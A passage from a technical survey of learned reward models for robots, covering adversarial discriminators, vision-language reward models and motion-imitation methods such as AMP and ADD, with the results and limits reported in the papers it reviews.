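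For goals given as images, later work has used DISCERN's cosine similarity more than its guessing game. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) trains a robot to navigate to the place in a photograph, and gives a reward of 1 when the similarity between learned features of the current view and the goal reaches 0.8. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the features that a pretrained video generator computes for the current scene and for the goal. Such features aren't learned by testing what the agent can control, so they could in principle include things it can't control, such as the fish.

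Relabelling is difficult with images because the agent needs a way to tell whether it has reached a new goal. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried counting only exact matches as successes, which let a simulated arm learn to reach a point but not to push an object or put one in a bin. Contrastive methods, which learn to tell the states that follow an action from unrelated ones, did better. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) uses a learned similarity function to judge whether the agent ended near its goal, because fixed distances between observations can be meaningless for sensors such as lidar. *ChronoSRL* (2026) uses regression to fit the distance between a state and a goal to the recorded time the agent took to get from one to the other. Like Durugkar and colleagues' discriminator, it measures distance in time, but it needs no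 adversary.

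## Robot manipulation from camera images

A robot that learns from camera images needs a way to detect whether it has completed its task, such as putting a cup on a coaster. Engineers often use motion capture, extra sensors or a purpose-built vision system, which they have to set up again for each task. A discriminator trained on images of the finished task could replace these. But even a small colour image of 84 × 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers, most of which are irrelevant to the task, and the discriminator's output can depend on any of them.

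### Frozen success classifiers

The simplest approach is to train a network to distinguish images of success from other images, freeze it, and use the logarithm of its predicted probability of success as the reward. This classifier is a discriminator whose negative examples all come from before the agent began to learn. Its scores are arbitrary for states unlike its training images, and some will be high by accident.

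High accuracy does little to stop an agent from exploiting a classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts one failed state in 1,000. An agent that practises for tens of thousands of steps will probably reach some of these states, and each earns the same reward as the real goal. If one of them is easier to reach than the goal, the agent learns to go there instead.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called VICE in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. It works like GAIL, except that the real examples show only successful outcomes, so nobody has to demonstrate how to reach them. As in GAIL, the policy's own states serve as fakes, so if the policy exploits a state that was wrongly given a high score, that state's score falls.

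VICE takes the form of its discriminator from AIRL:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Only f is learned, because the policy already supplies π(a|s), its probability of taking action a. The reward is the log-odds, which simplify to

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The first term estimates the log-probability that the state counts as a success, and the second rewards the agent for varying its actions. Even if D settles at 0.5 everywhere, f can differ between states and actions. The theory is only approximate because, as Fu and colleagues note, it ignores changes in which states the policy visits.

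The experiments compared VICE with a frozen classifier, trained on negative examples from a policy that acted randomly, and with a true success signal that was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs.

| Simulated task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze (images) | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
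| Walk a four-legged "ant" to a goal | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push an object with an arm (images) | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE beat even the true signal on the two harder tasks, probably because its scores rise as the agent gets closer to the goal, whereas the true signal is sparse. With the frozen classifier, the ant started 3 metres from its goal and ended 2.71 metres away. It may have exploited a false positive, or the reward may have been equally low everywhere it went, but the distances aren't enough to tell which.

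### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real arm with 80 success images per task, since photographing 10,000 would be tedious. Their version of VICE uses images from all of the robot's past experience as the discriminator's fakes, so the robot needs far less practice. At regular intervals, a person also labels one image to indicate whether the task is complete.

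The method always asks about the image with the highest score since its last question. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than the more usual choice, the image the classifier is least sure about. A policy exploits the classifier's false positives, which can only occur among high-scoring states.

Mixup, which trains the discriminator on blends of two images and their labels, also smoothed the scores. For example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% other image gets the label 0.7. Mixup helped considerably on two of three simulated tasks and slightly hurt performance on the third.

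On the real robot, they tested the questions and the policy's own negatives separately and together. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

| Task | Robot time | Questions | Frozen classifier | Questions only | Own negatives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
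| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled at most 0.4% of the robot's steps. In the combined method, a "no" answer changes nothing because the state already counts as a fake. The advantage over using the policy's negatives alone must therefore come from the "yes" answers, which add new successes to the original 80. These added successes probably also offset those that the method, like AGILE, wrongly labels as failures.

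The shelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest one. A single goal image would have forced it to use the same slot every time. The cloth task shows why the reward needs camera images. When Singh and colleagues instead rewarded the gripper for getting close to its final position, it moved there in a straight line without draping the cloth over the box.

### Irrelevant details

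The discriminator can also separate real from fake by details irrelevant to the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found this in simulated arms that learned from 100 human-controlled demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block with a blue and a green one nearby. GAIL's discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration.

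Two tests support this diagnosis. The discriminator scored its training demonstrations near 1 but classified 25 new demonstrations as the agent's. The agent also did much better when its practice episodes began with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer identified the expert.

The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because its behaviour becomes more like the expert's and only the irrelevant differences remain. The generator in an ordinary GAN could remove these differences because it controls every pixel, but the robot can't change where the blocks lay at the start, just as the player in Seaquest can't move the fish.

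Żołna and colleagues argue that general regularisation can't solve this, because the discriminator has to see where the red block is and ignore only the others. Their method, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode to identify what is irrelevant. The arm has done almost nothing by then, so any difference between the expert's early frames and the agent's has little to do with the task. Write G(E, A) for the usual discriminator objective on expert frames E and agent frames A, and E₀ and A₀ for the early frames. The discriminator maximises

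G(E, A) − 1[accuracy on early frames ≥ ½] · G(E₀, A₀)

The bracket equals 1 while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and the second term then trains it to misclassify them. Once accuracy falls below half, the term switches off. This keeps accuracy on early frames near chance. The spare blocks look much the same later in the episode, so a discriminator that can't use them to classify early frames should also have difficulty using them in later ones.

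TRAIL also ends a practice episode early once the score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps, which keeps most successes out of the fake examples. The GAIL baseline in the table does the same, so the two methods differ only in TRAIL's constraint. Żołna and colleagues report rewards rather than success rates. An episode earns one point for each of its 200 steps in which the block is lifted. The figures are approximate and show the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training.

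| Task | Without the constraint | With it (TRAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 165 | 155 |
| Lift, two extra blocks | 30 | 180 |
| Lift, no image distortion in training | 115 | 165 |
| Lift, two extra blocks, no image distortion | 5 | 10 |

The constraint didn't improve performance on plain lifting, but it made a sixfold difference when there were extra blocks to ignore. Even with the constraint, TRAIL failed with the extra blocks unless the discriminator's training images were randomly distorted. TRAIL still worked when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations, a change that lowered the baseline's performance.

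Some success at imitation does not prove that the discriminator's scores are informative. In another experiment, Żołna and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame, the most extreme saturation possible. On plain lifting, the agent still earned about half of TRAIL's reward, because the demonstrations were also in its replay memory, where the value network could learn that states like the expert's lead to reward. With the extra blocks, this agent earned a reward of less than 5.

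TRAIL can only suppress details that are visible at the start, so the discriminator could still identify the expert from, for instance, a shadow that the arm casts later. Using more than 20 early frames lowered performance, presumably because the arm had begun the task by then. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) addresses the same problem by regularising the discriminator towards features that stay predictive outside the training set.

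### Translating human video into robot images

Human video is easier to collect than robot demonstrations, but any discriminator could easily tell the two apart by whether they show a hand or a gripper, which is irrelevant to the task. In *AVID*, Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019) removed this difference by translating each frame of human video into a picture of the robot.

pix2pix would have needed matching pictures of the person and the robot in the same position. AVID uses CycleGAN, which learns from two unpaired collections. One generator, G, turns human images into robot images, and another, F, turns robot images into human ones. Their discriminators are unconditional, so a cycle loss has to tie each translation to its input. It requires a picture translated there and back to return to itself:

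E[‖x − F(G(x))‖₁] + E[‖y − G(F(y))‖₁]

Cycle consistency is a weaker constraint than pix2pix's L1 loss. If G always moved the cup to the left and F always moved it back, the cycle loss would be zero, but the translated cup would still be in the wrong place. AVID relies on the two collections having similar camera angles and a similar layout of arm and objects.

To teach a robot to make coffee, Smith and colleagues spent about 20 minutes filming 30 human demonstrations and some aimless human movement. They also recorded the robot moving at random, sometimes with a cup already in its gripper. After the human videos were translated into robot images, a person chose the frames that mark the end of each stage, such as the cup standing in the machine. The researchers then trained a success classifier for each stage, with the chosen frames as positives and other robot images as negatives, and used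 its log-probability as the reward.

The robot plans its actions with a learned model of how the scene changes. When the classifier's score passes 0.8, a person confirms or rejects the success with a key press. A confirmed image becomes a positive example for the classifier. After a rejection, the robot moves around at random near that state and asks the person to label several more images. This gives the classifier negative examples near the state it misjudged. If the score stays below 0.8, the robot goes back to the previous stage and tries again, so people rarely have to reset the scene.

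| Method | Source of demonstrations | Coffee making | Cup from a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | human video | 80% | 70% |
| Imitating whole translated videos | human video | 0% | 0% |
| Planning in pixels, same stages | human video | 0% | 0% |
| Behavioural cloning | a person steering the robot | 90% | 40% |

These rates are the share of ten trials in which the robot completed every stage. Training took 131 key presses for the coffee task and 126 for the drawer task. The coffee rate slightly overstates the robot's performance, because a trial counted as a success if the gripper came within 5 centimetres above the button, and a programmed movement pressed it.

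Some translations were visibly wrong. The gripper was displaced in one coffee image, and the cup was deformed in one drawer image. These images serve as positive examples for the classifier, so errors in them affect what it learns to count as success. It can learn to reward the wrong gripper position, or it may score a correct outcome too low because the real cup isn't deformed.

A more general risk is that the classifier could separate positives from negatives by traces of the translation alone, since at first every positive is a translation and every negative is a real photograph. TRAIL was built to prevent this kind of shortcut. Confirmed successes help because they add real photographs to the positives. Smith and colleagues say that the labels reduce false positives and offset translation errors, but they report no run without labels. Using only a few frames per video probably helps too,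 since a method that imitates the whole video has to follow every faulty frame.

### Reward models built on vision-language models

VICE, TRAIL and AVID need new examples and a new discriminator for every task. Most robot reward models from 2025 and 2026 are instead vision-language models, networks pretrained on images and text, that have been fine-tuned to score a video of a robot against a written instruction. Like conditional discriminators, they score a pair of inputs, but they are trained by ordinary supervised learning and usually stay frozen while the robot learns.

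The reward model needs examples of failure, but robot datasets contain mostly successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made failures from successes by cutting videos off before the end and by rewriting instructions so that the video fulfilled them only partly or not at all. Each rewritten instruction forms a mismatched pair with its video, and some of these pairs are near misses. Another model filtered out invalid rewrites.

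Their benchmark asks for a progress score from 1 to 5, and people verified every example. The average error over its groups of robots was:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, last of 22 | 1.607 |

The artificial failures greatly reduced the 4B model's error. Removing the shortened videos raised it from 0.845 to 1.075, and removing the rewritten instructions as well raised it to 1.450.

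Lee and colleagues then trained a policy on a real robot arm, using rewards from three sources. Before this training, the policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of trials and opened a drawer in 10%. Training with rewards from RoboReward 8B raised these success rates to 50% and 80%, compared with 10% and 45% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 75% and 90% for a person's judgement.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model learns to predict progress t/T for frame t of a T-frame demonstration, and to predict which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. The comparisons let it learn from failed attempts, whose frames are hard to label with progress values. It also trains on demonstrations played partly backwards, with falling progress labels.

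They tested reward models on 976 videos from scenes none of the models had trained on. The first column gives the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos. The second measures how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Model | Progress correlation | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |
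| GVL (GPT-5 mini with a prompt) | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboDopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ranking score is a better guide to a model's value as a reward than the progress correlation, because a model that only tracked elapsed time would correlate perfectly with progress. When Liang and colleagues trained their model on progress labels alone, the correlation was still 0.93 but the ranking score dropped to 0.31. RoboDopamine was at a disadvantage because it was tested without the goal image it normally receives. Each paper's own model came first on that paper's test set, so the exact order may not hold on other data.

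Other tests found weaknesses that such averages can hide. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) reports that 14 vision-language models gave unstable progress estimates from single images and were sensitive to the camera's viewpoint. In *ProgressCompass* (2026), progress models made large errors without the right context, and supplying it cut those errors by 77% to 82%. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) shows that rewording the instruction can change the reward for the same recording.

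### Success and exploitation can rise together

A policy can exploit a frozen vision-language reward model, just as it could exploit the frozen classifiers of 2018. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on scores from a vision-language model that had not been fine-tuned. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed its nut-assembly task.

Fine-tuned reward models fail less obviously. Liang and colleagues used reward models to improve a real robot's policy that initially succeeded in 20% of trials. Robometer's reward raised the success rate to 85%, and RoboReward 4B's raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake.

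In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Robometer has the same fault. They trained policies in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers when an upper drawer was already partly open, then ran some of the policies on a real arm.

| Reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 8.3% |
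| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested |
| True completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about a sixth of the failures, so they had little effect on its overall accuracy. Someone who looked only at the success rate would also miss this problem and conclude that the learned rewards worked.

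Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy π₀. The best policy then gives each attempt τ a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where r is the reward and a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer attempts score equally, and high enough to multiply their weight by e relative to all other failures. Starting from the rates in the table, successes would rise to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts to 25%. If only successes scored highly, they would rise to 36% and wrong-drawer attempts would fall to 11%. An error can therefore grow even if it scores no higher than success, as long as it scores above the attempts it replaces.

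Researchers can check this before training, because the check requires only the initial policy's attempts and their scores. In a second task, the robot had to stack one cube while another served as a decoy. Luo and colleagues predicted in which of three arrangements training with Robometer's reward would make the robot perform worse. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, and it didn't rise in the other two.

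The fix leaves Robometer frozen and changes its input. It renders each attempt again with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. In simulation, success then reached 31.3% and wrong-drawer attempts stayed at 16.0%. The method needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, which makes it hard to use for training directly on a real robot.

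Both reward models were trained on mismatched instructions, and RoboReward's included near misses, but evidently neither model learned to tell one drawer from another reliably.

### Adversarial training in newer reward models

Neither RoboReward nor Robometer uses adversarial training. Both are trained on large, varied datasets meant to cover failures in advance. Another model, DenseReward, learns from failures generated in simulation (*Yuheng*, 2026). Updating a model with billions of parameters while a robot practises would take far more computation than updating VICE's small network.

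Some smaller progress models still learn adversarially. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to estimate task progress from the first, current and goal images. While the agent practises, the network keeps training on expert videos, but it also trains on the agent's own images, with a target of 0.9 times its current estimate. An estimate of 0.8 gets a target of 0.72, and if the network reaches that, the next target is about 0.65. This "push-back" is a milder form of labelling the agent's states as fake.

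On six simulated tasks, PROGRESSOR beat GAIL and two other learned rewards in most cases, and push-back helped most with opening a door and using a hammer. On a simple reaching task, the agent soon succeeded, but its return later declined. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back was penalising behaviour already close to the expert's. *ProgAgent* (2026) also uses adversarial push-back, to reduce false positives in states that look familiar but the agent hasn't explored.

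## Simulated characters and legged robots that imitate motion

Robot manipulation has largely moved to frozen reward models, but co-trained discriminators are still common in teaching simulated characters and legged robots to move like people or animals. The examples come from motion capture, which records the position of every joint many times a second. These recordings contain no motor commands, so the learner has to discover through practice which commands produce the movement.

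The main alternative to a discriminator is a hand-designed tracking reward. DeepMimic, a widely used method from 2018, plays the recording in step with the simulation and compares the two frame by frame. Its reward has five terms for errors in quantities such as joint rotations and velocities:

r = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−αᵢ ‖errorᵢ‖²)

Someone has to choose every weight w and scale α, and may have to choose them again for a different motion or body.

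### Adversarial motion priors

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) replaced this comparison with a discriminator in *AMP*, short for adversarial motion priors. AMP works like GAIL, except that its discriminator scores a transition between two consecutive states, s and s′, because motion capture provides no actions. The discriminator minimises

E_rec[(D(s, s′) − 1)²] + E_agent[(D(s, s′) + 1)²] + (w/2) E_rec[‖∇D(s, s′)‖²]

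The first two terms form a least-squares loss that pulls the scores of recorded transitions towards 1 and those of the agent's transitions towards −1. The third is a gradient penalty with w = 10. Unlike the usual Wasserstein penalty, it applies only to real examples and pushes the discriminator's slope towards 0 rather than 1, so the policy is less likely to overshoot the recorded motion.

The score becomes a style reward between 0 and 1, which AMP adds to a task reward:

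r_style = max[0, 1 − ¼(D(s, s′) − 1)²]

r = w_task r_task + w_style r_style

The task reward might measure how closely a character follows a commanded speed. Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 in every task they tried.

If a transition has density a in the recordings and b in the agent's motion, D = (a − b)/(a + b) minimizes the least-squares loss alone. The style reward is then 1 − (b/(a + b))², which is 0.75 for a transition equally common in both and 0 for one that never occurs in the recordings. Peng and colleagues chose the least-squares loss because the usual logarithmic one saturates. But it can't prevent saturation by itself, because a perfect discriminator would score all of the agent's transitions at −1 and give them no reward. In their tests, the gradient penalty mattered more than any other component. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the finished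 motions had visible flaws.

### Style instead of poses

AMP's discriminator receives two moments of motion, without a reference pose or timing information, so its style reward doesn't measure the distance to any particular pose. Two characters walking half a stride out of step can earn the same style reward, whereas a tracking reward would penalise at least one of them heavily. The discriminator doesn't receive the task's goal either, so the task reward has to supply the target, much as L1 loss does in pix2pix.

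This freedom lets the agent combine recordings. In one task, a character had to walk up to a target and punch it. Each recording showed only walking or only punching, but the character learned to do one after the other. Another character, trained on 434 seconds of mixed walking, jogging and running, changed gait to suit the commanded speed and earned 0.90 of the maximum task return. When trained only on walking, it earned 0.46 because it never learned to run.

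AMP copies motions less precisely than DeepMimic-style tracking does. Peng and colleagues also trained characters to copy single recordings with no task reward, and compared them with characters trained by tracking. They aligned the motions in time before measuring the error, so differences in timing did not add to it. AMP still had the larger error on 18 of 20 motions. The average joint error for walking was 3.0 centimetres with AMP and 1.8 with tracking, and for a backflip it was 15.0 with AMP and 7.6 with tracking.

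Instead of learning the front flip, AMP's character shuffled forwards to avoid falling. Survival bias may have contributed, since the style reward is never negative and a fall usually ended the episode. When Peng and colleagues removed joint velocities from the discriminator's input, a character that should have rolled sometimes held a fixed pose on the ground.

### From animation to robots

A style reward can also replace a long list of penalties for unwanted behaviour. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this on the A1, a four-legged robot, in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. A simulated A1 rewarded only for following a commanded velocity learned to move by vibrating its legs, too violently to try on the real robot. Engineers usually prevent this with extra reward terms, and one established design has 13. Escontrela and colleagues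 replaced these terms with an AMP discriminator trained on 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd. The simulated robot then followed its commands using less energy per distance travelled than with the 13 terms, and the policy also worked on the real robot.

The energy result may be due more to the dog's recorded motion than to the algorithm. In their survey of rewards for imitating motion, Li and colleagues warn that naturalness and energy use depend heavily on the recordings, so they are poor measures for comparing learning methods.

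A single discriminator for the whole body also needs recordings of the whole behaviour. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* by using several discriminators, each for only some body parts. One can compare the legs with recordings of walking while another compares the arms with recordings of someone aiming a weapon. Each objective has its own value network, and the method scales the objectives' contributions to the policy update equally, so nobody has to weight the rewards by hand.

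AMP-style rewards are now routine in humanoid control. *RoboStriker* (2026) uses one to keep a boxing robot's movements human-like. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains one discriminator for locomotion and another for recovery, each on sequences of five states. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) adds an adapter to an AMP discriminator and keeps training the discriminator on its original objective.

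### ADD and the single positive example

An animator who wants a character to reproduce one exact performance needs more precision than AMP provides. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) designed *ADD* (adversarial differential discriminators) for this purpose. At each step, ADD subtracts the character's features from those of the reference motion at the same moment. The features include the position and rotation of the root (the pelvis) and the positions, rotations and velocities of the joints. The discriminator receives only the resulting errors, Δ. The agent's errors are its fake examples, and its only real example is Δ = 0, meaning perfect tracking.

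The discriminator maximises

log D(0) + E[log(1 − D(Δ))] − λ E[‖∇D(Δ)‖²]

and the agent's reward is GAIL's, −log(1 − D(Δ)). The discriminator replaces the weights and scales of a tracking reward. As the agent reduces one kind of error, that error becomes less useful for telling Δ from zero, and the discriminator has to rely more on the others.

Without the gradient penalty, this would fail completely. The agent's error is never exactly zero, so the best discriminator gives 1 to zero error and 0 to everything else, and a small error gets the same reward as a fall. To see what the penalty changes, suppose there is only one error, always of size δ, and the score changes linearly between 0 and δ. With λ = 1, the best scores are as follows.

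| Agent's error δ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with the penalty | 0 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Reward with the penalty | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The gradient penalty discourages steep slopes in the discriminator's output, so the discriminator can't easily give very different scores to two nearby points. The agent's score therefore rises as its error shrinks, though large errors still receive no reward.

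AMP's penalty applies to real examples, but ADD has only one real example, so Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to the agent's errors instead. They compared five versions. Tracking was most accurate when they penalised the slope at the agent's errors, or both there and at zero. Penalising it only at zero did worse, and using no penalty or the usual Wasserstein penalty did much worse still.

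### How ADD differs from an identity pair

SPIRAL's identity pair also uses a perfect match as its real example, but its discriminator receives both images and may ignore the target. ADD's discriminator can't do this, because subtraction turns every identity pair into the same input, zero. Changing the reference changes the errors, and normally the score. The subtraction already makes the comparison, so ADD needs no mismatched pairs.

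Subtraction makes sense only when the two inputs have matching parts. A joint angle can be subtracted from the same joint angle, but subtracting two photographs gives pixel differences, which are uninformative when objects don't overlap. ADD's features also describe only the character's own body, so they contain nothing like the fish in Seaquest. The drawback is that the discriminator receives the error without the pose. A five-degree knee error gets the same score whether the character is standing or about to jump, even if it matters much more for the jump.

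Like SPIRAL, ADD relies on an imperfect discriminator. When the only real example is zero, an optimal Wasserstein discriminator outputs minus the length of Δ, by the same argument as for SPIRAL's target image. This would be a fixed tracking reward that weights all features equally, so the designer would have to choose their scales again.

### ADD against a hand-designed reward

Zhang and colleagues compared ADD with DeepMimic and AMP on a simulated humanoid. The table gives the average position error in metres, including error in the root's position, for some of the motions. A double kong is a parkour vault, and LaFAN1 is a motion-capture collection, of which they used about an hour and a half.

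| Motion | AMP | DeepMimic | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.132 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Run | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.165 |
| Cartwheel | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| Backflip | 0.267 | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| Double kong | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Roll | 0.141 | 0.115 | 0.152 |
| LaFAN1 subset | 0.438 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

ADD had a lower error than DeepMimic on nine of the 15 motions and collections, tied on one and did worse on five. Its motion was usually smoother too, with a smaller joint velocity error on 13 of the 15. On the double kong, DeepMimic's character tripped over the boxes and then ran in place, while ADD's cleared them. DeepMimic also needed careful retuning when Zhang and colleagues switched from the humanoid to a simulated robot.

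The comparison isolates the effect of the reward but puts DeepMimic at a disadvantage. DeepMimic normally ends an episode when the pose strays too far from the reference, which prevents the character from learning an easier movement instead. Zhang and colleagues turned this off for every method because AMP has no reference pose to stray from. Without it, DeepMimic got stuck in half of its training runs on the backflip and cartwheel. The error measure in the table penalizes AMP more, since a character that walks perfectly but out of step with the reference has a large error.

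The character trained with ADD also substituted easier movements for harder ones. It lay down and got up again instead of rolling, and stayed standing instead of doing a sideflip. When imitating a run, it had trouble keeping its root in the right place. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gradient penalty keeps the discriminator from giving enough weight to the root's position, which is only three numbers in a long list.

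The same list of errors can also include task goals. When the character also had to follow a commanded direction and speed, ADD had the lowest motion and velocity errors of the three methods. ADD also works without motion recordings. On a simulated four-legged robot with 12 objectives, it produced a more natural gait than a hand-tuned reward but followed the commanded speed slightly less accurately.

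Copying one exact motion has a single right outcome, as does pix2pix's labelling task, where plain L1 loss beat the discriminator. In motion copying, however, the discriminator does better than the hand-designed distance on several acrobatic motions and roughly equals it on most others, without needing the weights that the distance requires.

### The case for hand-designed features

Li and colleagues think discriminators are overrated. A tracking reward gives informative feedback at every frame, and a designer can see which term is low and change its weight. Training is more stable because the reward doesn't change. With a discriminator, the designer can influence the motion only indirectly, and has to deal with saturation and policies that reproduce only a narrow part of the recordings.

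Li and colleagues also dispute several claimed advantages of discriminators. Someone still has to choose the features that the discriminator receives. It can't detect important differences if it receives too few, and it overfits and saturates if it receives too many. The scale of each feature also acts as a hidden weight, which can end up too small, as ADD's trouble with the root position shows. They see no inherent reason why policies trained with discriminators should transfer better to real robots, since transfer depends more on measures such as varying the simulated physics during training.

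Discriminators have a clear advantage when it is unclear which reference frame the agent should match. They can learn from large unlabelled collections of motion without aligning the agent with a recording. They also allow the agent to depart from the recordings when the task requires it, which a tracking reward penalizes. Newer tracking systems reduce this problem by using learned representations of motion, which help a policy move smoothly between recordings, or by relaxing the tracking when it conflicts with the task.

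Li and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether fidelity or flexibility matters more. This is sensible, but their survey reports no experiments of its own, and ADD doesn't fit neatly into the division because it uses a discriminator for precise tracking.

To counter saturation, the robot-learning systems WASABI and HumanMimic use Wasserstein objectives to keep scores informative when the discriminator is strong. To increase variety, systems such as ASE and CALM give the policy an extra code that selects among behaviours, and train it so that different codes produce visibly different motion. Neither remedy changes the motion recordings, which can themselves cause saturation.

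### ADP scores forces and momentum

AMP's features describe how a body looks in motion. They include no contact forces, which matter more than appearance when a robot has to recover from a push. In *ADP* (adversarial dynamics priors), published in July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept AMP's least-squares loss and bounded reward but changed what the discriminator receives:

- the velocity of the robot's centre of mass
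- its angular momentum and how fast that is changing
- the force on each foot, relative to the robot's weight
- whether each foot is on the ground
- the commanded velocity and the current error in following it

The last item makes the discriminator conditional, because the same forces may suit one command but not another. The discriminator receives a window of eight consecutive steps.

The real examples come from a planner instead of motion capture. The planner treats the robot as a single rigid body with forces acting at its feet. For each commanded velocity, it finds a motion that follows the command with small forces and little rotation, without exceeding the available friction.

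Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controlled joints. They abruptly changed its velocity by 3 metres per second in each of four directions. AMP learned from the same planned motions, converted into joint movements.

| Reward added to the task reward | Stayed upright | Recovery time (s) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 10.52 | 2.89 |
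| Distance to average planned dynamics | 14.1% | 9.73 | 2.68 |
| AMP | 73.4% | 4.76 | 1.30 |
| ADP | 91.4% | 2.48 | 0.84 |

The last two columns count each fall as a fixed penalty, so they partly repeat the first. Lee and colleagues also report the largest push that each robot survived more than 80% of the time, 115.5 newton-seconds for ADP and 99 for AMP. These values are one step apart in the test. The AMP figure also conflicts with the table, where AMP survived a push of 99 newton-seconds only 73.4% of the time.

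The second row is a hand-designed reward on the same features as ADP, and it did very badly. This may not be strong evidence for the discriminator, because the hand-designed reward may have been a weak one. It measures the distance to the average of many planned windows, which probably come from every phase of the stride. In such an average, each foot is always partly on the ground, which never happens in a real stride. For the same reason, a pixel loss favours grey when several colours are plausible.

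ADP's success rate also depends on the choice of features and window length. It fell from 91.4% to 30.5% without the foot-contact signals and to 45.3% without angular momentum, but only to 82.0% without the contact forces. Shortening the window from 8 steps to 4 lowered it to 49.2%, and lengthening it to 16 lowered it to 33.6%. Lee and colleagues suggest that long windows expose differences in timing between the planner's simple model and the full robot, which the policy can't remove. These results support Li and colleagues' point that a designer who uses a discriminator still has to choose features.

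The tests on a real G1 were demonstrations without measured success rates. Lee and colleagues also note that they didn't compare ADP with AMP trained on high-quality motion capture, and that nothing in ADP's reward requires natural joint movements.

### Recordings that the robot can't perform

Retargeting converts a person's recorded motion into joint angles for a robot with different proportions. If the conversion considers only geometry, the robot's feet may slide or sink into the floor, and some movements may require more than its motors can deliver. A discriminator can then distinguish the converted recordings from the robot's own motion by these flaws alone, however well the robot learns, because the robot can't reproduce them. Peng and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that some recorded transitions may be impossible for the agent, but found that imitation usually worked anyway.

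In *PDM*, short for parallel-policy distribution matching, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) stopped using the recordings as the discriminator's real examples. Their method trains two policies from scratch at the same time, in the same simulator:

1. The tracking policy follows the retargeted recording, using a hand-designed reward like DeepMimic's.
2. The task policy receives a task reward plus an adversarial reward, and never observes the recording.
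3. The discriminator treats the tracking policy's states as real and the task policy's as fake, looking at three steps at a time.

The simulated robot has performed every real example, so all of them are physically possible in the simulator. Only the task policy goes onto the physical robot.

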